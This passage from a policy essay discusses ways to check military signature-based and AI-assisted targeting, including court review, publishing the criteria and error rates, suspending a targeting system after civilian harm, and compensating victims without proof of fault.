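The judges had some good reasons for holding back. They have access to less intelligence than the military does, and they can't easily tell whether a commander chose well under pressure. These reasons are stronger for a single strike than for a signature, which officials approve in advance and use many times. Judges regularly review such general rules in other fields.

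Israel's Supreme Court examined targeting criteria in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It discussed which activities make a civilian a target, without banning the practice or approving it as a whole. Driving ammunition to fighters counts, for example, but selling them food does not. The court also required thoroughly verified information about each person's identity and activity, and an independent investigation afterwards, and said the state should in some cases compensate innocent victims. The judgment shows that a court can examine targeting criteria without directing a war, but it did not ensure that the army would follow them. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, the army relied on a 20-second check that the target was a man, which hardly meets the court's standard.

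### Publishing the criteria and the error rates

The simplest proposal is to publish the criteria, so that people who know the area can say who else would match them. The US government has released related documents after lawsuits. In 2014 an appeals court made it publish much of a legal memo on the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al-Qaeda in Yemen. In 2016 the government released Barack Obama's 2013 rules for strikes, but neither document listed the signatures.

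The ACLU and other groups are trying to obtain the Justice Department's memo on the boat strikes. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected two of the government's grounds for secrecy. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026) quotes his finding that the Defense Department had treated the memo as its "effective law and policy". But he held that the memo might still be protected as advice to the president, depending on how widely officials had shared it, and ordered the government to give him the details in private. The government asked him to withdraw the order. In his *Opinion & Order* (2026) of 27 October, Engelmayer refused and called the government's arguments baseless. Releasing the memo may not reveal the three targeting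 criteria, because Pete Hegseth set the targeting rules in a separate order.

The military's best objection to disclosure is that fighters would learn the signature and avoid it. That is a good reason to keep some traits secret, such as a pattern of SIM card changes. It is a much weaker reason to hide the definition of "affiliate", since a trafficker can't easily stop being one and a fisherman needs to know what would put him in danger. Publishing an error rate would reveal even less, because knowing that a detector was right for 80 per cent of the people it marked would not help a smuggler escape it.

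Obama ordered yearly public counts of combatants and civilians killed outside war zones, but Donald Trump dropped the requirement in 2019. His officials called it superfluous and said it distracted intelligence staff from their main job. The Pentagon still had to report civilian deaths to Congress, but that report did not cover the CIA. An inspector general or a judge with a security clearance could investigate a random sample of people who matched a signature and publish only the result.

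*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) proposes questions for lawmakers to ask the Defense Department about AI in targeting and its protections for civilians. A good question would be what share of the people or buildings a system recommends turn out to be lawful targets, and how this was determined. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development and recommendations to attack.

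Hudson (2026) says in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the bill does not go far enough. He borrows an idea from software companies, which sometimes stop releasing new versions when a service fails too often. Under his proposal, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the targeting system in similar missions until independent reviewers had checked the data and approvals. The government would also have to explain the system's role publicly.

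Commanders could reply that suspending a system during a war might get soldiers killed, or make staff return to a slower method that kills more civilians. An enemy might also invent deaths to trigger a suspension, though Hudson's demand for credible evidence partly addresses this. The first objection is harder to answer, and the answer depends on whether the system protects civilians, which the military would need to have measured.

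### Paying without proof of fault

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2022) that states should pay for the civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not the attack was lawful. Families would have to show that the attack killed a civilian, but not what the attacker believed or how he chose the target. That would remove the questions of intent and reasonable mistake that make attacks based on a wrong signature so hard to prosecute.

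The United States makes such payments only when it chooses to, and regards them as expressions of sympathy rather than debts. Congress authorised up to $3 million for them in 2020, but the Pentagon paid nothing that year. The amounts vary widely. Germany gave $5,000 to each of about 100 families after the Kunduz tanker strike. Giovanni Lo Porto's family received about 1.2 million euros from the United States. The bin Ali Jaber family says a Yemeni security official handed a relative a plastic bag containing $100,000 and told him it came from the Americans.

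Governments worry that compensation would be expensive, attract false claims and seem to admit that lawful attacks were wrong. The cost argument looks weak for the boat strikes. Isacson and Walsh cite an estimate that the munitions for one strike cost between about $268,000 and $1.07 million, so paying each family $100,000 would often cost no more than the attack. False claims are a more serious problem, especially at sea, where there may be no body and the only other witnesses are dead.

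Payment alone would not correct a signature, and a government might even use it to avoid explaining one. Faisal bin Ali Jaber, who brought the American lawsuit, offered to drop it in return for an apology and an explanation. But a serious claims office would have to find out who each victim was. If it gave its findings to the people who choose signatures, they would learn which civilians had matched them and why.
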